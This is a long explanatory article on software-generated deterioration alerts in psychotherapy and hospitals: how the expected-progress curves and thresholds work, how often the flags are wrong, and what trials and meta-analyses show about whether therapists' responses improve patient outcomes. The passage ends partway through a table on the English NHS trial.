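# Machine-generated deterioration alerts and whether clinicians act on them

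## What is a deterioration alert, and why would a clinician need one?

A deterioration alert is an automatic warning to a clinician that a patient is getting worse, or is likely to. In psychotherapy, the warning usually comes from software that compares a patient's answers on a short questionnaire with those of earlier, similar patients at the same point in treatment. In hospitals, it is based on vital signs and medical records. The idea of sending patients' scores back to their therapists is about 25 years old. According to *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), more than sixty studies have tested it since 2001.

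In this invented case, a therapist is about to see a man for his fifth session of treatment for depression. Before each session, he answers nine questions about his symptoms on a tablet in the waiting room. His scores so far are 13, 12, 14, 17 and 19, where higher is worse. The therapist thinks the treatment is going well because he has begun to talk about his father, he arrives on time, and he thanked her last week. Four minutes before the session, she opens his record and finds a red signal beside the graph of his scores.

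Lucock, Halstead and colleagues (2015), in *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, describe two British National Health Service therapy services that used a signal like this. Therapists got a colour for each patient just before session five. Green meant the patient's score on a ten-question form had improved by at least 5 points, red meant it had worsened by at least 5, and amber meant anything in between. The services deliberately set the threshold for red a little low because they preferred too many warnings to too few.

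### The questionnaires

The clinic has this graph because it practises routine outcome monitoring, in which patients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire during treatment so that staff can track their progress. If the scores go back to the therapist, and often to the patient, to guide what happens next, the treatment is called feedback-informed therapy. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring*, Barkham, de Jong and colleagues (2023) divide the practice into phases of collecting the data, feeding it back and adapting the therapy, and stress that each phase depends on the one before.

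Most of the trials rely on a handful of forms. On all of the ones below, a higher score is worse.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Total score | Worsening that counts as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | 0–27 | 6 points |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | 0–21 | 4 points (5 in some trials) |
| OQ-45 | Distress, relationships and daily roles over the past week | 0–180 | 14 points |

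The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) work the same way. The patient rates how often they have had each symptom, such as poor sleep or uncontrollable worry, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), and the ratings add up to the total score.

The OQ-45, or Outcome Questionnaire-45, is broader. Its main developer, the psychologist Michael Lambert of Brigham Young University, describes how it works in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015). Patients take about five minutes to rate 45 statements from 0 to 4 by how often each applies. Nine statements are positive ("I am a happy person") and are scored in reverse. People in the community who are not in treatment average about 45 points, and patients at outpatient clinics average about 81. A score of 64 or more is in the range typical of patients.

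The OQ-45 form grew partly out of Lambert's consulting work for a managed-care company, which wanted its case managers to spend their time only on patients who were not responding. Lambert also has a financial interest in the system as a partner in the company that sells it, and much of the early evidence for alerts comes from Lambert's research group.

### How much worse counts as worse?

People's answers wobble. Someone who scores 13 one week and 15 the next may have had a bad night or read a question differently. So researchers ask whether a change is larger than the questionnaire's own measurement error could plausibly produce, and for this they mostly use the Reliable Change Index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991. The calculation has two steps:

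- standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)
- smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

SD is the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores in a reference group, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, where 1 would mean no error. The formula includes √2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. The 1.96 sets the threshold so that error alone would exceed it, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

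Lambert reports a reliability of .93 for the OQ-45 and a standard deviation of 18.57 among people not in treatment. Those figures give a threshold of 13.6 points, in line with the 14 that researchers use for the American original and the Dutch translation. Scores vary more among clinic patients (SD 24.82), and using their standard deviation in the same formula raises the threshold to about 18. The threshold is a reasoned convention that would change with other reasonable inputs. For the GAD-7, NHS Talking Therapies, England's public therapy programme, uses a threshold of 4 points, while some trials use 5.

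Reliable deterioration is a worsening of at least the threshold amount. The man in the invented case qualifies because his PHQ-9 score rose from 13 to 19, exactly 6 points. He might have got a red signal even without reaching the threshold, because many systems compare the patient with an expected treatment response curve, the range of scores predicted from earlier patients' records. These systems can label someone "not on track" who has merely failed to improve.

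A patient who starts at 22 or above on the PHQ-9 cannot meet the definition of reliable deterioration, because the scale stops at 27. A worse score also doesn't show that therapy caused the decline. Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) point out in *Negative effects in psychotherapy* that events outside treatment may be responsible, and that some distress is a temporary and useful part of treatment, as when an anxious patient begins to face what they have been avoiding.

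Lambert and Shimokawa (2011), in *Collecting Client Feedback*, estimate that 5 to 14% of clients worsen during treatment, and Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, put the figure at 5 to 10%. The rate varies considerably by setting. Rozental and colleagues cite a study of routine care in which 6.9% of patients deteriorated in psychiatric services and 1.8% in primary care. Patients who don't change are much more common. Lucock and colleagues cite an older review of routine practice, covering more than 6,000 patients, in which 8% deteriorated reliably and 56% showed no reliable change.

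Trials compare groups, so they need a different measure, usually the effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Given the standard deviation that Lambert reports for clinic patients, a d of 0.2 on the OQ-45 is a gap of about 5 points between group averages, and 0.5 is about 12. Both are smaller than the 14 points that count as reliable change in one person, but a modest average gap can come from a few patients who did much better and many for whom nothing changed.

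Barkham, De Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback*, translate an effect size (d) of 0.15 into a success-rate advantage of about 8%. This means that if one patient were picked at random from each group, the patient from the better-off group would have the better outcome about 54 times in 100, against 46 for the other. Effects of 0.36 to 0.53 correspond to advantages of roughly 20 to 29%.

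### Would the therapist have noticed anyway?

Trained therapists who see a patient for an hour a week tend to think they don't need a form to tell them he is getting worse, but they seem to overestimate how many of their patients benefit. In one American survey, practitioners put that share at about 85%, and 90% of the practitioners placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession. Only 26% of those invited replied, perhaps the more confident ones. A partial replication in Britain got a lower estimate of 65%. Lambert puts the measured figure at about two-thirds in clinical trials and closer to one-third in routine care.

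The best-known test of whether therapists can recognise deterioration is by Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk for Treatment Failure*. They recruited 40 therapists at a university counselling centre, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals. For three weeks, after every session, each therapist recorded whether they expected the client to finish treatment worse off than at the start, and whether the client was already worse off.

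The conditions were fairly favorable to the therapists. They knew that the study was a contest between novices, veterans and a statistical method. They also knew the OQ-45 cut-offs that the researchers would use to determine who had deteriorated, though they could not see their clients' scores. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients could be expected to deteriorate, and predicting deterioration had no consequences for the client.

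Therapists made predictions for 550 clients, 40 of whom ended treatment reliably worse. They had predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made that correct prediction, and the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who deteriorated.

According to Lambert's later account, the statistical method identified 36 of the 40 patients from questionnaire data collected over the same period. In the original abstract, it identified all 40 by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. The difference of four patients hardly affects the comparison.

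Lambert gives the therapists' three predictions out of 550 as 0.01%, as do de Jong and colleagues, but the correct figure is about 0.5%. Someone probably rounded the proportion, 0.0055, up to 0.01 and then added a percent sign.

Some of the gap comes from the form of the question. Therapists had to answer yes or no, and when only one client in twelve deteriorates, a sensible forecaster will say no for nearly everyone unless the evidence is strong. A statistical rule flags anyone past a cut-off, even when deterioration remains the less likely outcome, so it catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, which the next section covers. Still, if the therapists had accepted the reminder that 8% of clients deteriorate, they should have expected around 44 bad outcomes as a group, and they predicted only three. They also did badly on the second question, which required no forecasting.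 Lambert writes that therapists saw nearly 40% of clients as improved when those clients were reporting more symptoms than at intake. Presumably that means 40% of the clients who had worsened, not of all 550.

*Predicting Youth Treatment Failure* (Salisbury, 2014), a dissertation from Lambert's university, repeated the comparison with children and adolescents in managed care and community clinics. Clinicians predicted none of the treatment failures.

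Therapists may notice decline after it has happened even if they can't predict it. Hatfield and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the notes therapists write after each session. Their study took place at a different university counselling centre, where clients filled in the OQ-45 before every session but therapists got no warnings. Of 4,253 clients with at least two scores, 386 started in the clinical range and scored 14 or more points worse at some later session. The researchers drew 214 of these charts at random and kept the 70 in which the same therapist had seen the client at both sessions, within the first ten sessions.

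In 15 of the 70 notes (21%), the therapist had recorded that the client was worse. Two notes recorded an improvement and six recorded no change. Most of the notes (41) had nothing on the client's progress.

A gradual decline over five or ten sessions is hard to spot, so the team then looked for cases that nobody should miss, in which scores jumped by 30 points or more from one session to the next, over twice the reliable-change threshold. They found 41 that met the same criteria, and 13 of the notes (32%) mentioned the worsening.

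Notes may not record everything a therapist noticed. A therapist may see that a client is doing badly but write only about the client's row with a flatmate. Six of the 70 notes, and five of the 41, gave the OQ-45 score without comment, and counting all of those as "noticed" raises the figures only to 30% and 44%. The most relevant detail for alerts is that therapists at this centre scored the questionnaires themselves, often after the session, and the result often went into the client's chart. Even so, most of their notes showed no sign of that information.

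### The hospital version

Hospitals have the same problem, but with less time to act. A patient on an ordinary ward may deteriorate towards cardiac arrest or sepsis over some hours, while a nurse with many other patients checks on them now and then. An early warning system is software or a scoring chart that uses vital signs and records to estimate which patients are about to get worse. Britain's National Early Warning Score gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and a total of 5 or more should prompt an urgent review. Newer systems run statistical models over the whole electronic record. The warning may go to the bedside nurse, to a doctor or to a rapid response team, a group of staff, usually with intensive-care skills, who can be called to a deteriorating patient outside intensive care. The person who sees the alert is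 therefore often not the person who can change the treatment, a complication that a therapist working alone does not have.

### From alert to benefit

In the invented clinic, the red signal helps the man only if several things happen. The software has to issue the alert, which it can't do if he skipped the questionnaire or softened his answers because he likes his therapist. She has to see the alert, and on a full day she may not open the graph. She has to believe it despite her own impression that he is opening up. Then she has to act, by asking him about it, taking the case to her supervisor or changing the plan, and what she does has to help.

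If any of these links breaks, the patient is no better off than if nobody had flagged him. The losses also compound. If, for illustration, each of the five links held four times out of five, about a third of deteriorating patients would benefit (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), even though no single link would look like a failure.

Hatfield and colleagues' notes give limited evidence of what therapists do after noticing that a client is worse. Of the 21 notes in the main sample that recorded a worsening or at least a worse score, five showed the therapist continuing treatment as before and seven contained no treatment decision. None showed the therapist discussing the therapeutic relationship with the client, which is a standard thing to check when therapy goes wrong. In a postal survey, a different, self-selected group of 36 therapists gave a long list of things they usually do when a client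 gets worse, with referral for medication at the top.

The links are not always separate in practice. For example, a clinic can require a supervisor to review every red signal, whether or not the therapist believes it. But the chain matters when interpreting trials. If patients whose therapists got alerts did no better than the rest, the predictions may have been poor, the therapists may never have looked at the alerts, or they may have looked and agreed but had nothing useful to offer. These problems need different fixes, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the patients' final scores alone.

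## How does the software decide that a patient is off track, and how often is it wrong?

The usual way of comparing a patient with earlier, similar patients dates from around 2001, when Finch, Lambert and Schaalje published recovery curves for the OQ-45 and turned them into an early warning system (*Psychotherapy quality control*, 2001). Many later systems follow the same steps.

### Drawing the expected curve

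The first step is to group past patients by how unwell they were at the start. In *Presidential address* (2007), Lambert explains that the team sorted the records of 11,492 people from university counselling centres, outpatient clinics, private practices and employee assistance programmes into 50 bands by first OQ-45 score, with at least 220 people in each. Bands near the average could be a single point wide, but those at the extremes had to be wider because they covered scores that few patients had.

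Next, the statisticians fit a growth curve to each band. Patients tend to improve quickly in the first sessions and more slowly after that, so the curve uses the logarithm of the session number. A simple version looks like this:

score at session t = a + (b + v) × log₁₀(t) + e

Here a is the starting score and b is the average change among patients in that band, which is negative because scores normally fall. The term v is how much faster or slower than average a patient improves, and e is the variation from one week to the next. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the curve starts at a. It predicts as much improvement between sessions 1 and 10 as between sessions 10 and 100.

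The spread of v and e shows how far patients usually stray from the average. Statisticians use it to draw a prediction interval, a band around the curve that should contain a chosen share of similar patients. In eight English NHS trusts, Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, 2018) tested a system that uses an 80% interval. Higher scores are worse, and at any given session about 10% of comparable patients should score above the interval and about 10% below it. The software flags patients who score above it.

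The man from the invented clinic had PHQ-9 scores of 13, 12, 14, 17 and 19. If patients who start at 13 improve by 5 points on average for every tenfold increase in sessions, his expected score at session five is 13 − 5 × 0.70, or 9.5. If similar patients' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points around the curve, the upper edge is 1.28 × 6 = 7.7 points higher, at 17.2. His score of 19 is above that edge. A week earlier the edge was at 17.7, and his score of 17 was just below it.

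The software can also flag a patient who hasn't gotten worse. Suppose people who start at 90 on the OQ-45 usually reach 72 by the tenth session, and the software flags scores above 86 at that point. It would flag someone who still scores 90 because they haven't improved.

The assumed logarithmic shape doesn't fit every group. Kwan and Rickwood (2020), in *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health*, built curves from the records of 63,840 people aged 12 to 25 at Australian youth centres. Those who started with a poor quality of life improved quickly, levelled off and then sped up again late in treatment. Time in weeks also fitted the data better than the number of sessions.

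### What the colours mean

Therapists who use the OQ-45 software get the result as a colour. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, summarise the code:

- White: the patient is functioning in the normal range.
- Green: progress is adequate, and the plan needs no change.
- Yellow: progress is not adequate.
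- Red: the patient is not making the expected progress and is at risk of dropping out or of a bad outcome.

In the 2001 method, a red signal means that the patient's score is among the worst 10% expected at that session, and a yellow signal means that it is among the worst 15% but not the worst 10%. The yellow threshold is about one standard deviation from the expected score, or very roughly 14 points. Lambert chose 10% for red partly because about 10% of patients deteriorate in therapy. In the group's trials, both yellow and red patients count as not on track.

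Those two tenths match less closely than they seem to. The worst 10% at session four includes people having a bad week who will be fine by session eight, and every new session is another chance to cross the line. If each reading had an independent one-in-ten chance of crossing it, ten readings would flag 65% of patients (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real share should be lower because one patient's scores tend to move together. Lambert puts it at 20 to 40%, depending on the clinic's patients.

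### Rules written by hand, and patients who look alike

Besides the "empirical" version that uses the curves, the OQ software has a "rational" version with rules written by experts. *Methodological background of decision rules and feedback tools for outcomes management* (Lutz, Stulz and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical hand-written rule from a German health insurer's project. Patients who were severely ill at the start got a positive rating only if they had improved reliably and reached the healthy range. Moderately ill patients only had to improve reliably, and for mildly ill patients any improvement was enough. Any patient who reliably worsened got a negative rating.

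A clinic can use a rule like this without an archive of thousands of past patients, and a therapist can explain it to a patient in a minute. But it ignores how quickly comparable patients usually improve. *Bridging the feedback implementation gap* (Ramsperger, Witthöft and Bräscher, 2024) reports that earlier comparisons on the OQ-45 favoured the statistical version. In one from 2002, the statistical version identified every patient who deteriorated, while the hand-written rules identified 81%. In a 2006 replication, the statistical version identified 81% and the rules 69%.

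The nearest-neighbour method finds the past patients most like the new one and uses their average progress as the expected curve. Lutz and colleagues borrowed it from avalanche forecasting, in which forecasters find the past days most like today and count how many had avalanches. They adopted it because an ordinary growth model assumes that a given characteristic, such as a previous hospital stay, affects every patient's progress in the same way, which they thought unlikely. Ramsperger and colleagues used the 30 closest matches, judged on starting severity (which counted double), previous inpatient treatment, motivation, number of diagnoses and whether the patient had a personality disorder.

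### Why a rare outcome produces so many false alarms

Lambert cites five studies in which the OQ method detected 85 to 100% of bad outcomes before treatment ended. For children and adolescents, Kwan and Rickwood cite a range of 69 to 88%. These figures are impressive, but a system that flagged everybody would detect 100%. Judging an alert takes three numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients who go on to deteriorate whom the software flags.
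- Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate whom the software leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do go on to deteriorate.

A therapist looking at a red signal needs the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common deterioration is. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, better than anything in this section. It flags 63 of the 70. It also flags 10% of the other 930, which is 93 people. Only 63 of the 156 flags (40%) are right. If 30 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same software is right 22% of the time, and if 500 do, it is right 90% of the time. The general formula, with p as the share of patients who deteriorate, is:

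positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suicide prediction is an extreme case. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) found specificities above 90% but sensitivities generally below 50%. Positive predictive values were very low despite the high specificity, because suicide and self-harm are rare.

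Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but makes the software miss more real cases. *Monitoring of palliative care outcomes for nursing home residents with dementia* (2026) reports on a model of repeated short-term deterioration that had a sensitivity of 36% and a specificity of 91% with the threshold at a predicted risk of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 29% raised sensitivity to 79% and reduced specificity to 61%.

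### The English trial, worked through

The control arm of the English trial illustrates these numbers well because its therapists never saw the signals, so they can't have changed the outcome by responding to them. The researchers still worked out which of the 1,057 patients the software would have classed as not on track. The table counts a patient as deteriorated if either their PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score got reliably worse.

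| Control arm | Reliably deteriorated | Neither | Reliably improved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on track | 68 | 225 | 317 | 610 |
| On track | 8 | 126 | 313 | 447 |
| Total | 76 | 351 | 630 | 1,057 |

The software classed 57.7% of patients as not on track, including 68 of the 76 who deteriorated, a sensitivity of 89%. Specificity was poor, as only 439 (45%) of the 981 patients who did not deteriorate were not given this label. The positive predictive value was 11%, so about nine in ten flagged patients did not reliably deteriorate, and 52% of flagged patients reliably improved.

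Flagged patients still deteriorated about six times as often as unflagged ones (11.1% against 1.8%). But about 7% of all patients deteriorated, so a flag raises a patient's estimated risk only from 7% to 11%. A therapist learns more from the absence of a flag, which lowers the estimate to 1.8%.

The other 542 flags count as mistakes if the purpose is to predict deterioration, but a flag may also be meant to catch patients who are merely stalling. Of the flagged patients, 48% did not reliably improve, compared with 30% of the unflagged. By that standard about half the flags were right, though flagging patients at random would have been right 40% of the time.

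Delgadillo and colleagues estimate that control patients classed as not on track for depression finished about 5.6 points higher on the PHQ-9 than those on track, after allowing for starting score and number of sessions. That is close to the 6 points that count as a reliable change in one person. The flag separates a worse-off group from a better-off one quite well, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular patient will end treatment worse than they began.

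The 11% may make the alerts look less accurate than they are. Control therapists had ordinary graphs of their patients' scores and regular supervision, so they may have noticed and reversed some of the same declines, which the table would count as false alarms. The PHQ-9 also has a maximum score, so it misses some real deterioration among the most depressed patients.

The 89% is probably too high, because the flag and the outcome come from the same questionnaires. The outcome was the score at the last session, and a patient whose PHQ-9 has risen by 6 points by then will usually be above the upper edge of the curve. A first flag at that session counts as a success in the table, even though it comes too late to be useful as a warning.

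How much this matters depends on how many crossings a patient needed to be labelled not on track, and when they happened. In their methods section, Delgadillo and colleagues describe not-on-track cases as those whose depression or anxiety scores went above the boundary, without specifying whether one crossing at any session was enough. The size of the flagged group suggests a lenient rule. With an 80% interval, only about a tenth of patients should be above the boundary at any one session, but patients had about six sessions on average and could cross on either of two questionnaires. The curves also came from a different service, whose patients may have improved faster, which would make the flagged group larger.

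### Seven rules on the same patients

In Ramsperger and colleagues' study, one signal at any time was enough to classify a patient as off track. They applied several rules to the records of 3,758 patients at a German university clinic, who had an average of 43 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients filled in a 53-question symptom form every 5 to 20 sessions. Only 110 patients (3%) ended treatment reliably worse. The percentages for the statistical methods below are the widths of the prediction intervals, and a 50% interval is narrow, so it is easy to cross.

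| Rule | Deteriorations flagged (of 110) | False alarms (of 3,648) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable worsening since the start | 56 | 130 | 30% |
| Reliable worsening, or a rise of 50% | 78 | 619 | 11% |
| Reliable worsening, or a rise of 35% | 90 | 727 | 11% |
| Expected curve, 95% interval | 54 | 260 | 17% |
| Expected curve, 50% interval | 89 | 1,103 | 8% |
| Nearest neighbours, 95% interval | 56 | 308 | 15% |
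| Nearest neighbours, 50% interval | 96 | 1,220 | 7% |

Nearest neighbours with the narrow interval flagged the most deteriorations, and the researchers concluded that the statistical methods beat the simple rules. They had decided in advance to put sensitivity first because they considered missing a failing patient worse than giving a needless warning. That choice is reasonable, but it largely determines which method comes out ahead. Nearest neighbours with the wide interval flagged exactly as many deteriorations as the plainest rule in the table (56) and raised more than twice as many false alarms. The best rule did not differ statistically significantly from the others on the area under the curve, which measures accuracy across all possible thresholds.

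The plain rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the same formula and questionnaire as the outcome. To check this, the team repeated the analysis on 2,506 patients with depression, using a separate depression questionnaire to decide who had deteriorated. The plain rule's positive predictive value fell from 30% to 14%, and the sensitivity of nearest neighbours with the narrow interval fell from 87% to 79%. Alert systems will usually perform somewhat worse when a different questionnaire is used to judge them.

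For patients whom the plain rule flagged correctly, the first warning came early, on average 29 sessions before the end of treatment.

Under the rule with the 50% rise, outcomes also worsened with the number of signals. Patients who got one signal finished treatment, on average, about where they had started. Those with two ended 0.28 standard deviations worse, and those with three or more ended 0.69 worse. Showing the number of signals would give therapists more information than a single alert, but waiting for a second or third signal uses up treatment time.

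### Does machine learning do better?

Newer predictors are mostly more accurate than expected curves, but not because their mathematics is more elaborate. An expected curve is usually fixed at the first assessment. In *Dynamic prediction of psychological treatment outcomes*, Bone, Simmonds-Buckley and Thwaites (2021) trained a model on 42,992 patients to make a new prediction at every session, then tested it on 30,026 patients from other English services. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who recovers than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The updating model averaged 0.80, against 0.70 for expected curves.

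In an earlier test, the model reached 0.59 at the first session and 0.81 by the seventh, so its predictions are weakest when there is most time to act on them. Neural networks and other complex methods did about as well as the simple updating model, and a version that used only the patient's first and latest scores was comparable to models with many more predictors.

Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, gave therapists predictions from a neural network trained on 45,876 people who had taken an internet therapy programme. Hisler works for the company that sells the programme. Starting from the third questionnaire, the network predicts whether a patient will reliably improve on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, and its accuracy was 83.9%. Predicting improvement for everyone in the English control arm would have been right 60%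 of the time, so 84% would be a real gain. Accuracy is less informative for a rare outcome such as deterioration. Predicting that nobody in that arm would deteriorate would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed every patient who did.

Both models predict improvement, which is common, so their high figures don't carry over to deterioration. The same applies to the Swedish predictor in *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression* (Philips, Mechler and colleagues, 2026), which was built to identify teenagers who would not respond to internet therapy. In the study's data, 37% did not respond. The researchers tried a random forest and other standard machine-learning methods, but the most accurate and stable model was a growth curve on the logarithm of time, similar to the 2001 method, with a personality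 questionnaire added. By week three it identified 80% of the non-responders in the test data, with a specificity of 68%.

The team also asked the therapists to pick out the teenagers at risk in the same week. The therapists identified 50% of the non-responders, with a specificity of 65%. They did worse than the model but far better than the therapists in Hannan and colleagues' study, who foresaw one in 40 deteriorations. A likely reason is that non-response is common enough for a sensible person to predict.

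The model performed differently when the Swedish team used it on new patients. Of 31 teenagers with complete data, 11 did not respond, and the model identified five of them (45%). It wrongly flagged one of the 20 who did respond. Five of its six flags were correct, which is a high positive predictive value, but with so few patients, one or two different outcomes would change it a lot. A threshold that looks well balanced in one sample may be too strict or too lenient in another.

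Models that predict symptoms of physical illness are no more accurate. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) reports areas under the curve of 0.66 to 0.73 for models that used hospital records to predict which cancer patients would report worse symptoms within 30 days.

Another approach is to base alerts on what patients say in sessions instead of on a form. Faust and colleagues transcribed 751 online sessions with 94 clients at a Californian training clinic and used a language model from 2019 to rate each utterance from very negative to very positive. With the statistical version of the OQ-45 alerts, language was most negative on average among red clients, but with the hand-written rules it was most negative among yellow ones. The ratings had a correlation of −0.31 with the OQ-45 total, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation in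 scores. The researchers compared the language with the alert colour from the same session, and did not test whether it could predict who would later get worse.

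## Did patients do better when their therapists received alerts?

On average, they did slightly better. Across all patients, feedback improves outcomes by about 0.15 standard deviations. For patients who were not on track, most estimates fall between about 0.2 and 0.3. Estimates from the first trials were much larger.

Researchers can study these patients separately because the software also flags patients in the control groups, whose therapists never see the warning.

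### The first trials

Michael Lambert's group published the first trial in 2001. They randomly assigned 609 clients at a large university counselling centre to two groups, and therapists received OQ-45 progress reports for clients in only one of them. Each therapist treated clients in both groups. The software flagged only 66 clients, about one in nine. Flagged clients in the report group stayed in treatment longer and were doing better at the end than flagged clients in the control group.

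By 2008, five more trials had followed, one in a hospital outpatient clinic and the rest at the same counselling centre. Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010), in *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, pooled the original data from all six trials, which covered 6,151 patients. Their best-known result is an effect size of 0.53, or about 12 points on the OQ-45, for flagged patients whose therapists received feedback. Among flagged patients, 9.1% of the feedback group ended treatment reliably worse, compared with 20.1% of controls.

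Those figures include only 136 of the 269 patients in the feedback group, but all 318 controls. To be counted, a flagged patient in the feedback group generally had to attend at least five sessions, fill in at least three questionnaires and provide a last score at least two sessions after the flag. Those conditions make sense for learning what feedback does for people who receive it, but the researchers didn't apply them to the controls.

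In the study's own data, 22.8% of flagged patients who left within five sessions deteriorated and 12.1% improved. Of those who stayed for six or more, 11.7% deteriorated and 39.9% improved. Removing the early leavers from only one group would therefore make that group look better even if the feedback did nothing.

Shimokawa and colleagues also ran an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they started in. When a patient stopped filling in forms, they used the last available score. The effect for flagged patients fell to 0.28, or 6.4 points on the OQ-45, and 13.6% of the feedback group deteriorated, compared with 9.1% in their other analysis. Based on the raw percentages, feedback prevented one deterioration for roughly every 15 flagged patients. When they pooled all patients, flagged or not, and all the forms of feedback in the six trials, the effect was 0.12,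 or about 3 points.

Even the 0.28 figure has weaknesses. In the second trial, a client's group depended on the semester in which they sought help. Because of the earlier results, the counselling centre made feedback standard practice when the fifth trial began. The last two trials therefore had no group without feedback, and the comparison with ordinary treatment rests on the other four.

### Larger pools, smaller numbers

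Other groups ran their own trials, and new reviews pooled the results. A 2016 review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 12 studies. It found an overall effect of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, and an effect of 0.22 for flagged patients. In 2018, Lambert's group published an updated analysis of ten OQ trials, which found effects of 0.14 overall and 0.33 for flagged patients.

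The most comprehensive analysis is *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, by de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021). It covers 58 studies, with an overall effect of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). Only 27 of the studies reported flagged patients separately, and the average effect for those patients was 0.17. Rognstad and colleagues pooled 39 studies and found a similar overall effect, 0.14, but a larger one for flagged patients, 0.29. Researchers still rely on these two analyses for evidence on flagged patients, as in the 2026 review *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*. The table's figures for Cochrane, Lambert's 2018 analysis and Rognstad come from the 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues.

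| Pooled analysis | Studies | Patients | Effect, all patients | Effect, flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues, leaving out early leavers from the feedback group | 6 | 6,151 | – | 0.53 |
| Shimokawa and colleagues, everyone | 6 | 6,151 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Cochrane, 2016 | 12 | 3,696 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Lambert's group, 2018 (OQ trials) | 10 | 7,509 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| de Jong and colleagues, 2021 | 58 | 21,699 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
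| Rognstad and colleagues | 39 | 13,807 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Most of the fall from 0.53 in the last column happens between the first two rows, which describe the same six trials, so new trials can't explain it. After that, the estimates for flagged patients show no clear trend, and the estimates for all patients hardly change. The analyses share many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

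There are still signs of a real decline. In the 2021 analysis, the reported effect fell by an average of 0.02 for each later year of publication. The effect averaged 0.23 in American studies and 0.11 in studies from other countries. De Jong and colleagues suggest several reasons: care systems and therapist training differ between countries, effects often shrink as a new treatment ages, and some newer trials give their control groups a light version of outcome monitoring. Those trials test only what feedback adds to a service that already tracks its patients.

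The 2021 estimate for flagged patients is lower than the others mainly because it includes different trials. When de Jong and colleagues applied their method to the trials in Lambert's 2018 analysis, they got 0.36, close to the original 0.33. Many of the added trials tested PCOMS, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, in which patients rate their wellbeing on four short scales at the start of each session and discuss the result with the therapist right away. In flagged patients, PCOMS studies averaged 0.08 and OQ studies 0.25. This fits the systems' purposes, since PCOMS is meant to start a conversation with every patient, while the OQ system is meant to identify the few who are doing badly.

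The pooled figures also mix alerts with plainer kinds of feedback. In 38% of the 58 studies, therapists got only raw scores, with no expected curve for comparison. For flagged patients, the effect was 0.04 with raw scores, 0.12 with comparison to an expected curve, and 0.36 when the system added clinical support tools. The 0.12 is probably the best available estimate of the effect of an alert alone.

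Only 26 studies had data on deterioration, the outcome that alerts are supposed to prevent. On average, 5.4% of control patients and 4.6% of feedback patients deteriorated, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, feedback prevents one deterioration for every 125 patients treated. Feedback patients also dropped out less often (20.9% against 24.5%), but that count includes people who left the study without leaving treatment and people who had fewer than three sessions.

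### The English trial

The trial by Delgadillo and colleagues, whose control group showed how often the red signal is wrong, is the largest in the 2021 analysis. It is also one of the better tests of alerts, because the control therapists already had graphs of their patients' scores.

The English trial began recruiting in 2016 and included 77 therapists from eight NHS trusts. The alert group had 39 therapists with 1,176 patients, and the control group had 38 therapists with 1,057 patients. Most therapists delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, either in full or as guided self-help, and patients had about six sessions on average. The trial randomised therapists rather than patients because a therapist who has learned to respond to alerts for some patients may treat the others differently too. Lambert's trials ran that risk, and any such change in treatment would have made the effect of alerts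 look smaller.

All the patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before each session. Therapists in the alert group saw the expected curve on the graph, and a red signal when a patient's score rose above it. They had 6.5 hours of training in a set procedure, which began with looking at the graph with the patient at the start of every session. If there was a red signal, they were to ask what might be getting in the way of progress, take the case to their supervisor ahead of other cases, make a plan and use later scores to check whether it was working.

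Final symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups as a whole. The benefit appeared among flagged patients, who made up 57.7% of both groups.

| Flagged patients | Alert group (678) | Control group (610) |
|---|---|---|
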